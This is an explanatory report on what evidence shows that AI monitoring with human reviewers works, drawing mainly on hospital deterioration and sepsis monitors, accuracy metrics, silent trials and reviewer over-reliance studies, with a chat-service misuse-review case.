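# What evidence should show that AI monitoring with human reviewers works

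## How monitoring with human review works and what it has to prove

In AI monitoring with human review, an AI system reads a stream of data and passes the cases that look dangerous to a person, who decides what to do. Hospitals use it to find patients whose condition is getting worse, breast-screening programmes use it to sort mammograms, and chat companies use it to find users who may be planning violence. AI developers have also begun to use it on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), with one system watching the actions of another. Below, the AI system is the monitor, the person is the reviewer, and a case that the monitor sends to the reviewer is a flag, which hospital staff usually call an alert.

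AI monitoring with human review is appealing because software can watch every patient at every hour or read every conversation, which no staff could do, and a person is there to catch the software's mistakes. Showing that it reduces harm is difficult. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have long studied why an accurate test can fail to help patients.

### A hospital ward and a chat service

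Patients on general wards can get worse between nurses' visits. According to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, this deterioration often goes unnoticed for long periods, although in most cases measurable changes in vital signs could have identified the patient. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, built a monitor for this problem and installed it in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, software uses laboratory tests, vital signs and other records to estimate each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care. When the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, the software alerts specially trained nurses at a remote site.

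Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) describes a system in which a remote nurse reads the patient's record and judges whether anyone needs to intervene immediately. If so, the nurse calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative consultation. Ward staff never see the raw alerts, because Kaiser wanted to limit alert fatigue, the tendency to stop heeding alarms when there are too many.

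OpenAI runs a comparable arrangement on ChatGPT. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools scan conversations and account behaviour for signs of violence and other misuse. Trained staff read what the tools flag and the surrounding conversation. They then dismiss the case, ban the account or refer the case for closer investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

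In June 2025 this system flagged an account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it without telling the police. Canadian police allege that eight months later the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. She added that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its newer rules. She also wrote that the attacker had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

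The victims' side gives a different account. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), plaintiffs allege that the team that reviewed the conversations saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, and that another part of the company overruled it. OpenAI disputes at least part of this. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a company executive as saying it is false that the head of global affairs took part in the original decision.

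### The five links

Between a danger and an averted harm lie five links, and all of them have to hold:

1. The danger shows in the data.
2. The monitor flags it.
3. The reviewer recognises it.
4. Someone acts in time.
5. The action prevents the harm.

Some dangers don't appear in the data. A patient can collapse without any earlier change in vital signs, and a person planning an attack may say nothing about it to a chatbot. Other dangers appear only in part. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence in a conversation.

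The two versions of the Tumbler Ridge case disagree about where the process failed. If OpenAI's version is right, the reviewers saw a correct flag but did not recognise an imminent threat, so better criteria or training might have helped. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and the failure lay with whoever had the power to act on it. A better monitor would not have prevented either failure, since the monitor had already flagged the user's account.

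Timely action depends on staffing, authority and routine. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, analysed how such factors in the delivery of care change the net benefit of a workflow triggered by a prediction. Whether action improves outcomes also depends on whether an effective remedy exists. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate but may still not improve outcomes because no effective treatment is available.

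Single cases are weak evidence about the last step, whether a referral rule prevents violence. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders decided against calling the police in that case too, and the employees know of no violence by him since. The two similar decisions had very different outcomes. Testing a referral rule would require many such cases and some idea of what would have happened under another rule.

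### Measures of accuracy and of effect

Four numbers describe how well a monitor separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Reviews per true case, which is one divided by the positive predictive value, is the average number of flags a reviewer must check to find one dangerous case. Clinical papers often call it the number needed to evaluate.

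Sensitivity and specificity describe the monitor's behaviour within each group, dangerous or harmless. The positive predictive value depends in addition on prevalence, the share of all cases that are dangerous:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When danger is rare, the second term in the brackets dominates, because even a small error rate across many harmless cases produces many false flags. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test caught nearly all infections and had a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her were infected at the time, so her chance of being infected was around 4%. The paper gives the prevalence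 of deterioration on hospital wards as about 2 events per 100 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). At that prevalence, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 66%. Lowering the specificity to 96% would reduce that to 33%.

Studies of monitors often report a different figure first, the C-statistic, also known as the area under the curve or AUC. It is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dangerous case than to a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on prevalence or on the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two made-up scores, with C-statistics of 0.93 and 0.88. The first catches more of the events but requires nine reviews per true case at a usable threshold, while the second requires only three. *AI Monitoring*,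 from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a real model for predicting readmission after heart failure that exceeded the standard AUC threshold, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted.

Operators can change the threshold to reduce false flags, but the monitor then misses more cases. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* shows this trade-off for the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use widely. At a positive predictive value of 5%, or 20 reviews per true case, the score had a sensitivity of 71.9%. At 10%, or 10 reviews per true case, sensitivity fell to 41.5%. Kaiser's monitor has a sensitivity of 49% at its alert threshold and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

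Results can also be counted per notification or per patient, and a vendor can quote whichever ratio looks better. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported in April 2026 that a monitor at Duke University Hospital had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. The reviewers' workload depends on the number of notifications, while the number of people who might benefit depends on the number of patients.

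None of these figures shows what happens after a case is flagged. Researchers distinguish process outcomes, which are changes in what staff do, from end outcomes, which are changes in what ultimately matters, such as deaths or injuries. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes process measures such as the time from an alert to a bedside check and the share of alerts with no record of being closed. The number of cases that a chat company refers to the police is also a process outcome. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the company gave no baseline, and the count alone does not show how many attacks the referrals prevented, if any.

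Process outcomes are quicker to measure and help to explain an effect, but they can mislead. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) treat a change in patient management as necessary but not sufficient for a health benefit when a test is supposed to work by improving treatment decisions. In the Kaiser study, by contrast, mortality was lower where the monitor was in use, but Escobar and colleagues could not identify the changes in care that might have produced the difference, so they could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture.

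### A worked example

Suppose a monitor covers 10,000 patient-days, 100 of which precede a serious event. These numbers are invented but realistic in scale. The prevalence is 1%, somewhat lower than Romero-Brufau and colleagues estimated. In the records Kaiser used to build its model, about 3% of hospital stays involved deterioration. Most stays last several days, so the rate per patient-day would be lower.

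The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 dangerous patient-days and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless ones, so reviewers receive 575 flags. The positive predictive value is 80 ÷ 575, or 14%, so a reviewer must check about seven flags to find one true case. Suppose that reviewers uphold 90% of the true flags and wrongly uphold 10% of the false ones, and that acting on a true case prevents the harm one time in ten.

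| Stage | Dangerous patient-days | Harmless patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| All patient-days | 100 | 9,900 |
| Monitor raises a flag | 80 | 495 |
| Reviewer upholds the flag | 72 | about 50 |
| Action prevents the harm | 7.2 | none to prevent |

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the reviewers spend about 96 hours to prevent 7.2 harms. They also trigger about 50 unnecessary actions, some of which may be risky themselves. About 93 of the 100 events still end in harm, even though most buyers would consider both the monitor and the reviewers good.

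Changing one number at a time shows where the benefit is lost. If the monitor caught every dangerous case, the number of harms averted would rise from 7.2 to 9. If reviewers never rejected a true flag, the number would rise to 8. If treatment worked one time in five, it would double to 14.4. Raising the specificity to 99% would avert no further harm, but it would cut the flags to 179 and the review time to about 30 hours, which could determine whether a hospital can run the system at all.

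Multiplying the links in this way assumes that each works equally well on whatever the previous one lets through, which is often doubtful. The monitor may find obvious cases that staff would have noticed anyway, or cases that are milder or earlier than those in which doctors tested the treatment. Staub and colleagues warn that the extra patients a new test detects are likely to have a different spectrum of disease, so previous treatment trials may not apply to them.

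So each link needs its own evidence. The 80% and the 95% can be estimated from old records. Estimating the 90% and the 10% requires a study of reviewers at work, because they may behave differently after seeing several hundred false flags. Neither kind of study gives information about the one in ten, which limits the benefit most in this example.

### What to compare with what

Developers often test a monitor against the people who will use it, for instance by giving the same scans to software and to radiologists. The result is of interest to people building monitors, but it doesn't show whether a hospital or company should add the monitor to its reviewers' work or carry on as before. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* states the general principle for medical tests, which is that researchers have to compare entire strategies of testing and treatment rather than single interventions.

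A monitor and a reviewer in sequence also perform differently from either one alone. In the invented example, adding reviewers lowers sensitivity from 80% to 72%, because they reject eight true flags, but raises specificity from 95% to 99.5%. Of the cases that lead to action, 59% are truly dangerous, compared with 14% of the cases the monitor flags. A test that only compares the monitor with the reviewer would not show these combined results. It would also miss the monitor's effects on people's habits, such as over-reliance, in which staff accept its output when it is wrong or treat the absence of a flag as a sign of safety.

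A monitor's benefit is the harm it prevents beyond what existing practice already prevents. The example's figure of 7.2 harms averted is correct only if nobody would have acted on those 72 patients otherwise. If nurses on ordinary rounds would have caught half of them in time and treated them with the same success, the monitor would avert only 3.6 harms for the same 96 hours of review. Review also takes staff time that could have gone to other patients. Escobar and colleagues recognised that attention to patients with alerts could harm others on the ward, and they checked mortality and length of stay among patients who never triggered an alert.

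What counts as existing practice depends on the monitor's role. Staub and colleagues distinguish tests that replace an existing test, tests added after existing ones, and triage tests that come before them. Kaiser's monitor is an addition, since ward nurses still observe their patients, and the study compared it with usual care without alerts. If a mammography system replaces one of two radiologists, it should be compared with both radiologists. On a chat service with hundreds of millions of users, the monitor does triage because no one could read everything, and the alternative might be to rely on reports from the public.

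Even a sound comparison with usual care doesn't show how much the AI contributed if other changes were introduced with it. Kaiser introduced a predictive model, a remote nursing team, dedicated rapid-response nurses and new procedures together, and Escobar and colleagues leave the model's separate contribution to future research. A hospital that wants to know whether it needs the AI component would have to compare the full program with one in which the same nurses use a simpler score.

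### Five different claims

A seller or operator who says that a monitor works may be making any of these claims:

- It is accurate: it flags most dangerous cases at a tolerable rate of false flags.
- It is usable: reviewers can keep up with the flags, understand them and continue to take them seriously.
- It changes action: staff act sooner or differently than they would have done without it.
- It improves outcomes: fewer people die or come to harm.
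- It is worth the cost: the benefit justifies the money and staff time, compared with other uses of them.

Evidence for one claim does not prove the next. The claims also don't have to hold in order, since a monitor that saves reviewers' time while patient outcomes stay the same may still be worth its cost.

Most published evidence concerns the items at the top of the list. *Is risk stratification likely* (2021) notes that tools for identifying people at high risk of an adverse event usually come with good performance statistics, but that there is little evidence on how far they work in practice and save money. The evidence on hospital monitors is similar. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 14 AI systems that hospitals had put into use to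 predict patients' deterioration. The review found analyses of past records for 12 of them, but a report of accuracy after the system went live for only one.

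## Accuracy tests on past records and silent running on live data

The easiest way to test a monitor is to run it on old records whose outcomes are already known. Nobody has to change how they work, and no patient is put at risk. But this test covers only the first two of the five links between a danger and an averted harm.

### How researchers score a monitor on old records

Researchers first pick a set of past cases, such as every adult who came to a hospital over a year, and a rule for deciding which were dangerous. Many of these studies concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. A common rule, Sepsis-3, requires signs of failing organs and of a suspected infection close together in the record. The rule counts an infection as suspected if staff ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes). The researchers then run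 the monitor on the data that came in before each event and count how often it would have flagged patients who developed sepsis and patients who did not.

The main result is usually the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the monitor ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The area covers every threshold, including those that would produce more alarms than a ward could handle. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, asks for sensitivity and positive predictive value at realistic alert thresholds as well, and adds that the definition of a case strongly influences the results.

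### One sepsis model in four health systems

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a model's accuracy can vary between tests. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers, including a University of Michigan team in 2021, found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. Its AUC in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version uses a more flexible type of model and trains on each hospital's own data.

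Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version did better at every site:

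| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and earlier research suggests that such cases are easier to predict than sepsis that begins during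 a hospital stay. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's accuracy figures, even for the same product. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### Six scores on the same patients

Comparing the AUCs of different products from separate studies is even less reliable. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 14 systems for predicting deterioration and found 21 different composite definitions of deterioration. Most of the definitions included transfer to intensive care, which depends on each hospital's admission rules as well as how ill the patient is.

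*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* avoids this problem by running six scores on the same 362,926 patient encounters at several hospitals. Three were AI models: eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and a score abbreviated as RI. The other three were simple point scores that a nurse can add up by hand: the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its successor NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score. eCART performed best, but NEWS beat the other two AI models. Compared with the Epic Deterioration Index, positive predictive value was at least 20% higher in relative terms for NEWS and more than 60% higher for eCART.

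At their high-risk thresholds, eCART gave a median warning of 11 hours before deterioration, NEWS 8 hours and the Epic Deterioration Index 1 hour. Earlier research suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration, so a one-hour warning could leave staff little time to prepare. But some of the hospital teams in van der Vegt and colleagues' review worried that if a warning came very early, clinicians would see nothing wrong with the patient yet and would not know what to do.

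The comparison makes NEWS a sensible minimum standard. A hospital that already uses it should ask how many more cases an AI model finds for the same number of alerts, which an AUC well above 0.5 doesn't show.

### When the monitor learns from the staff's own suspicions

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's record meets the formal criteria at three o'clock. If the monitor uses antibiotic orders as an input, its score will jump shortly after noon. An accuracy study will count this as nearly three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

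The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and Wong and colleagues list this as a likely reason for its poor results outside the company. One remedy is to evaluate only the predictions made before staff show any suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues devoted a 2024 paper, *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment*, to this kind of test. Wong and colleagues applied a version of it to the newer model. They moved the time of each event back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), and counted only earlier scores.

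The newer model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the older version's fell more. In Oregon, the newer model's median warning came 10.3 hours before the formal onset of sepsis but only 3.4 hours before the first sign of clinical suspicion. At Michigan, the figures were 7.3 and 7.1 hours. The newer model therefore seems to detect signs of sepsis before staff act on them, though how much earlier depends on the hospital.

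Even this correction may be incomplete. Nurses who are worried about a patient may measure vital signs more often or ask for routine blood tests, and a model's predictions can reflect that activity too. Orders in the record also show only roughly when a clinician first became concerned.

### Dangerous cases that nobody checks

An accuracy study can count a miss only if someone eventually recognised the danger. Under the Sepsis-3 rule, a patient whom nobody tested or treated for infection does not count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out untreated sepsis for this reason.

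In an invented example, staff treat 80 of 100 patients with sepsis and overlook the other 20. The monitor flags 48 of the treated patients and 5 of the overlooked ones. A study that relies on treatment records will report a sensitivity of 60% (48 of 80), when the true figure is 53% (53 of 100). It will also count the five flags on overlooked patients as false alarms, although those flags could have helped most. It will count the 15 patients whom both the staff and the monitor missed as correctly unflagged.

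Exclusions can also hide missed cases. Epic's newer model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The direct remedy is to have reviewers examine a random sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag. This takes a lot of work when danger is rare. In the invented ward from the first section, the monitor missed 20 dangerous patient-days among 9,425 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 470 records to find one miss. Drawing more of the sample from cases just below the threshold should find misses faster, but the analysis then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Chat companies face the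 same difficulty, because an audit limited to flagged accounts would have missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

### Repeated alerts on the same patient

The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Studies often reduce each hospital stay to its highest score, so a long run of false alarms counts as a single error.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), scored the newer Epic model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Scored once per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When each hourly reading was scored on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC dropped to 0.62 and the positive predictive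 value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-stay method makes the model look more accurate for two reasons. For patients who developed sepsis, it counts only the alerts from the eight hours beforehand and leaves out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also have much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model has fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them.

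Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

The Boston hospitals used Epic's general version without local training, which may explain part of the poor result. In Wong and colleagues' study, where every site had tuned the model to its own patients, the AUC per prediction was between 0.75 and 0.86 over a four-hour window. The hourly count can also be too harsh. An alert 20 hours before sepsis counts as false under an eight-hour limit, but might still be useful if the response is to put the patient on a watch list. When Wong and colleagues counted sepsis at any later point in the stay,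 the new model needed only four to eight alerts per case. A study should therefore count alerts as reviewers will receive them, over the period when a response could help.

### Choosing a threshold by workload

Statistical methods for choosing a threshold usually don't account for how many alarms the staff can handle. Youden's index, one of the most common, picks the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It gives the same weight to a one-point loss in either, even when harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by a hundred to one.

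Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, start from the workload. They studied 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital and a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Their method has four steps:

1. Define an alarm. Here it is any patient-day on which the score reaches the cutoff at least once, however often it does so that day.
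2. For every possible cutoff, calculate the number of alarms per 100 patient-days, the sensitivity and the specificity.
3. Keep only the cutoffs that produce between 3 and 10 alarms per 100 patient-days. For this model, those were scores from 23 to 39.
4. Among these, choose the cutoff with the highest sensitivity and a specificity above 95%. Since sensitivity falls as the cutoff rises, this is the lowest cutoff that meets the specificity requirement. It was 29.

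The table compares the result with Youden's index and with the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value.

| Method | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 84% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Workload limit | 29 | 59% | 95% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

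For a hypothetical hospital with 400 ward patients and ten minutes of review per alarm, Youden's cutoff would require almost 13 hours of review a day, while the cutoff set by the workload limit would require just over four. With the workload limit, however, the monitor misses about 41% of events instead of 22% and gives about half an hour less warning on average.

The range of 3 to 10 alarms has a weaker basis than the procedure suggests. Jang and colleagues took it from earlier studies of alert workload. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that nearly all the hospital teams in their review had set thresholds solely to keep the workload manageable, and ended up in the same range. The range therefore reflects what hospitals have been willing to accept and does not show that patients do best at that level. A hospital with more reviewers might reasonably choose a higher one. A team at Duke University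 gave up about 20% of its model's sensitivity to cut alerts from 11.9 to 6 a day per 100 patients.

The accuracy figures also warrant caution. Jang and colleagues calculated sensitivity for individual time points but alarms for whole days, so the two columns use different units. They also chose the cutoff and measured its performance on the same records. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model. When both scores were available, the model caught 52% of events and NEWS caught 23%, but the model also raised more alarms, 9.7 per 100 patient-days compared with 7.1.

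### Clinicians' opinions as the standard

For some monitoring tasks, the record contains no clear event to predict. For example, when a patient with heart failure measures her blood pressure at home, somebody has to decide whether the reading warrants a phone call that day. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent called Sentinel on this task. AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients remotely, built Sentinel on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. For each reading, the agent chooses what to look up in the patient's record, including medications, past readings and notes. It then assigns one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue.

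The test used 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight from 340 patients, all taken on a single day. Three reviewers from a panel of three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded each reading without seeing the agent's answer, and the majority grade became the reference. The panel graded every reading, including those the agent considered harmless, which avoids the problem of unchecked cases. But the panel was an unreliable standard, because all three reviewers agreed on only 43% of readings. On 33 readings they chose three different levels, so Kim and colleagues excluded those from the accuracy figures.

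On the remaining 467, the agent caught 23 of the 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that the panel considered urgent or worse. Its specificity for that combined group was 86%. Fixed thresholds caught 102 of the 104 but had a specificity of 59%. The agent rated 22.5% of readings as more serious than the panel did (overtriage) and 8.1% as less serious. Of the 56 readings the agent called emergencies, the panel agreed on 23.

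Kim and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements were the panel's mistakes. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one sided with the original panel in two cases and the other in one. After discussion, they sided with it in none. But they could read the agent's full reasoning, which may have persuaded them. Nobody re-examined the 38 cases that the agent had rated too low. The six clinicians on the panel are also co-authors of the paper.

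The paper also reports that the agent detected 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60% for individual clinicians, when each clinician was judged against two colleagues. These percentages are based on 40 comparisons drawn from the same 24 emergencies. The clinicians were also doing an unusual task, assessing isolated readings beside a prepared summary and taking a median of between 7 and 28 seconds over each. In ordinary work they might know the patient, look further into the record or telephone to ask how she feels. The agent could search the record, so the results may reflect this difference in working methods as well as any difference in judgement.

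Even a fair comparison would not show that patients benefit, because the study did not follow what happened to them. Nobody knows whether the extra escalations would have prevented a hospital stay or only caused worry and needless calls. Kim and colleagues point to TIM-HF2, a trial in which remote monitoring reduced deaths, but that trial tested a medical centre with physicians on duty day and night, not automated triage.

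The advertised cost of $0.34 per reading is similarly incomplete, because it covers the fees for using the AI model but not infrastructure, maintenance or clinical oversight. For 1,000 readings a day, the fees come to about $124,000 a year. The agent rated a third of all readings urgent or emergency, so staff would also have to handle about 330 flags a day. Assuming, for illustration, that each flag takes ten minutes, this would take 55 hours of staff time a day.

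### Silent running

Hospitals can test a monitor under more realistic conditions by running it on live data while nobody acts on its output. In van der Vegt and colleagues' review, these silent trials lasted from two weeks to ten months. Teams used them to set thresholds, see which kinds of patients triggered alerts, plan how to respond and find faults in the flow of data.

Live data are usually less tidy than old records. Nurses may enter vital signs late, and the live system may lack some of the data that the researchers had. Four teams in the review reported accuracy both on past records and in a silent trial, and the AUC fell in all four cases, from 0.92 to 0.89, from 0.87 to 0.86, from 0.81 to 0.75 and from 0.88 to 0.73. Accuracy may decline again after launch, even if the silent trial went well.

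Running the monitor silently also keeps it from influencing the results used to judge it. When staff can see an alert, it may prompt them to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. A useful alert can also look false if it leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested the new Epic model after it had gone live and could not rule out the first problem, although sepsis rates had not changed noticeably. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

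A silent trial can also measure the room for improvement on usual care. Because usual care continues during the trial, researchers can check whether staff noticed each correctly flagged problem on their own, and how much later.

Checking flags while patients are still in the hospital raises an ethical problem, because a researcher may find someone in danger whom the staff have missed. A silent trial therefore needs a rule for when to alert staff. Kim and colleagues had one even in their study of past readings, where any reading that a reviewer marked urgent or emergency went to the clinical team at once. Each such intervention protects a patient but weakens the comparison with usual care.

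Nobody responds to the alerts in a silent trial, so it cannot test whether reviewers would believe them, tire of them or rely on them too much, or whether acting on them would help. High accuracy is a poor substitute for that evidence. Among the systems with data on hospital deaths in van der Vegt and colleagues' review, the Mayo Clinic's had the highest AUC on past records, at 0.94. In-hospital mortality rose after that system was introduced, although the change was not statistically significant and the study had a serious risk of bias.

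## Experiments on how reviewers use what the monitor sends

Researchers study how reviewers treat a monitor's output by giving clinicians cases with known answers, along with assessments from a real or simulated AI system. They usually make some of the assessments wrong on purpose, because a good system's own errors would be too rare to study.

### How to measure over-reliance

In a complete experiment, reviewers judge some cases alone, some with correct AI advice and some with incorrect advice. The cases rotate between these three conditions so that none gets the harder ones. The AI's benefit is how far accuracy rises above the unaided level when the advice is correct, and the harm from over-reliance is how far it falls below that level when the advice is wrong.

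The unaided condition matters because people also make mistakes without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if the trainee's answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some trainees might have chosen that answer anyway, so this count can overstate the AI's influence.

Experiments should test separately whether reviewers accept false flags and whether they miss dangers the monitor didn't flag. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested whether readers accept false flags. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable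 without the mark, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The samples are small, but a shift as large as the inexperienced readers' would matter on a ward. If the reviewers in the invented example from the first section upheld half of the false flags instead of a tenth, they would trigger about 250 unnecessary actions instead of 50.

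To measure the second error, researchers include dangerous cases that the AI leaves unmarked, and compare the results with unaided reading of the same cases. This matters most where a person still looks at everything, as when a radiologist reads every mammogram with the AI's marks on it. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases can't make this error, because they never see the others. The nurses and doctors working around the system can still make it if they check a patient less often because no alert has come. Results for false flags don't establish how large this effect is, because a reader can examine and reject a false mark, but a missing mark gives no hint of where to look.

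### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study people who check AI outputs. Psychologists use this theory to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. It separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their readiness to object, which Langer and colleagues call response bias. A reviewer may fail to report an error because they don't notice it, or because they have doubts but don't raise them.

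The usual measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer objects to. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong outputs has a d′ of 0.

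Suppose three reviewers each check 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs objected to | Right outputs objected to | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | about 2 |
| Reluctant | 50 | 2 | about 2 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | about 1 |

The reluctant reviewer catches far fewer errors than the balanced one but is just as good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and might only need encouragement to reject more outputs. The suspicious reviewer catches as many errors as the balanced one but also rejects half of all correct outputs. A report that gave only the share of errors caught would make the balanced and suspicious reviewers look equally good.

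Estimating d′ for one person takes many cases. The formula gives an infinite d′ for a reviewer who raises no false alarms, so researchers have to apply a correction. The experiments below mostly report accuracy instead, which depends on both a reviewer's ability and their readiness to object.

### Wrong advice to radiologists and hospital doctors

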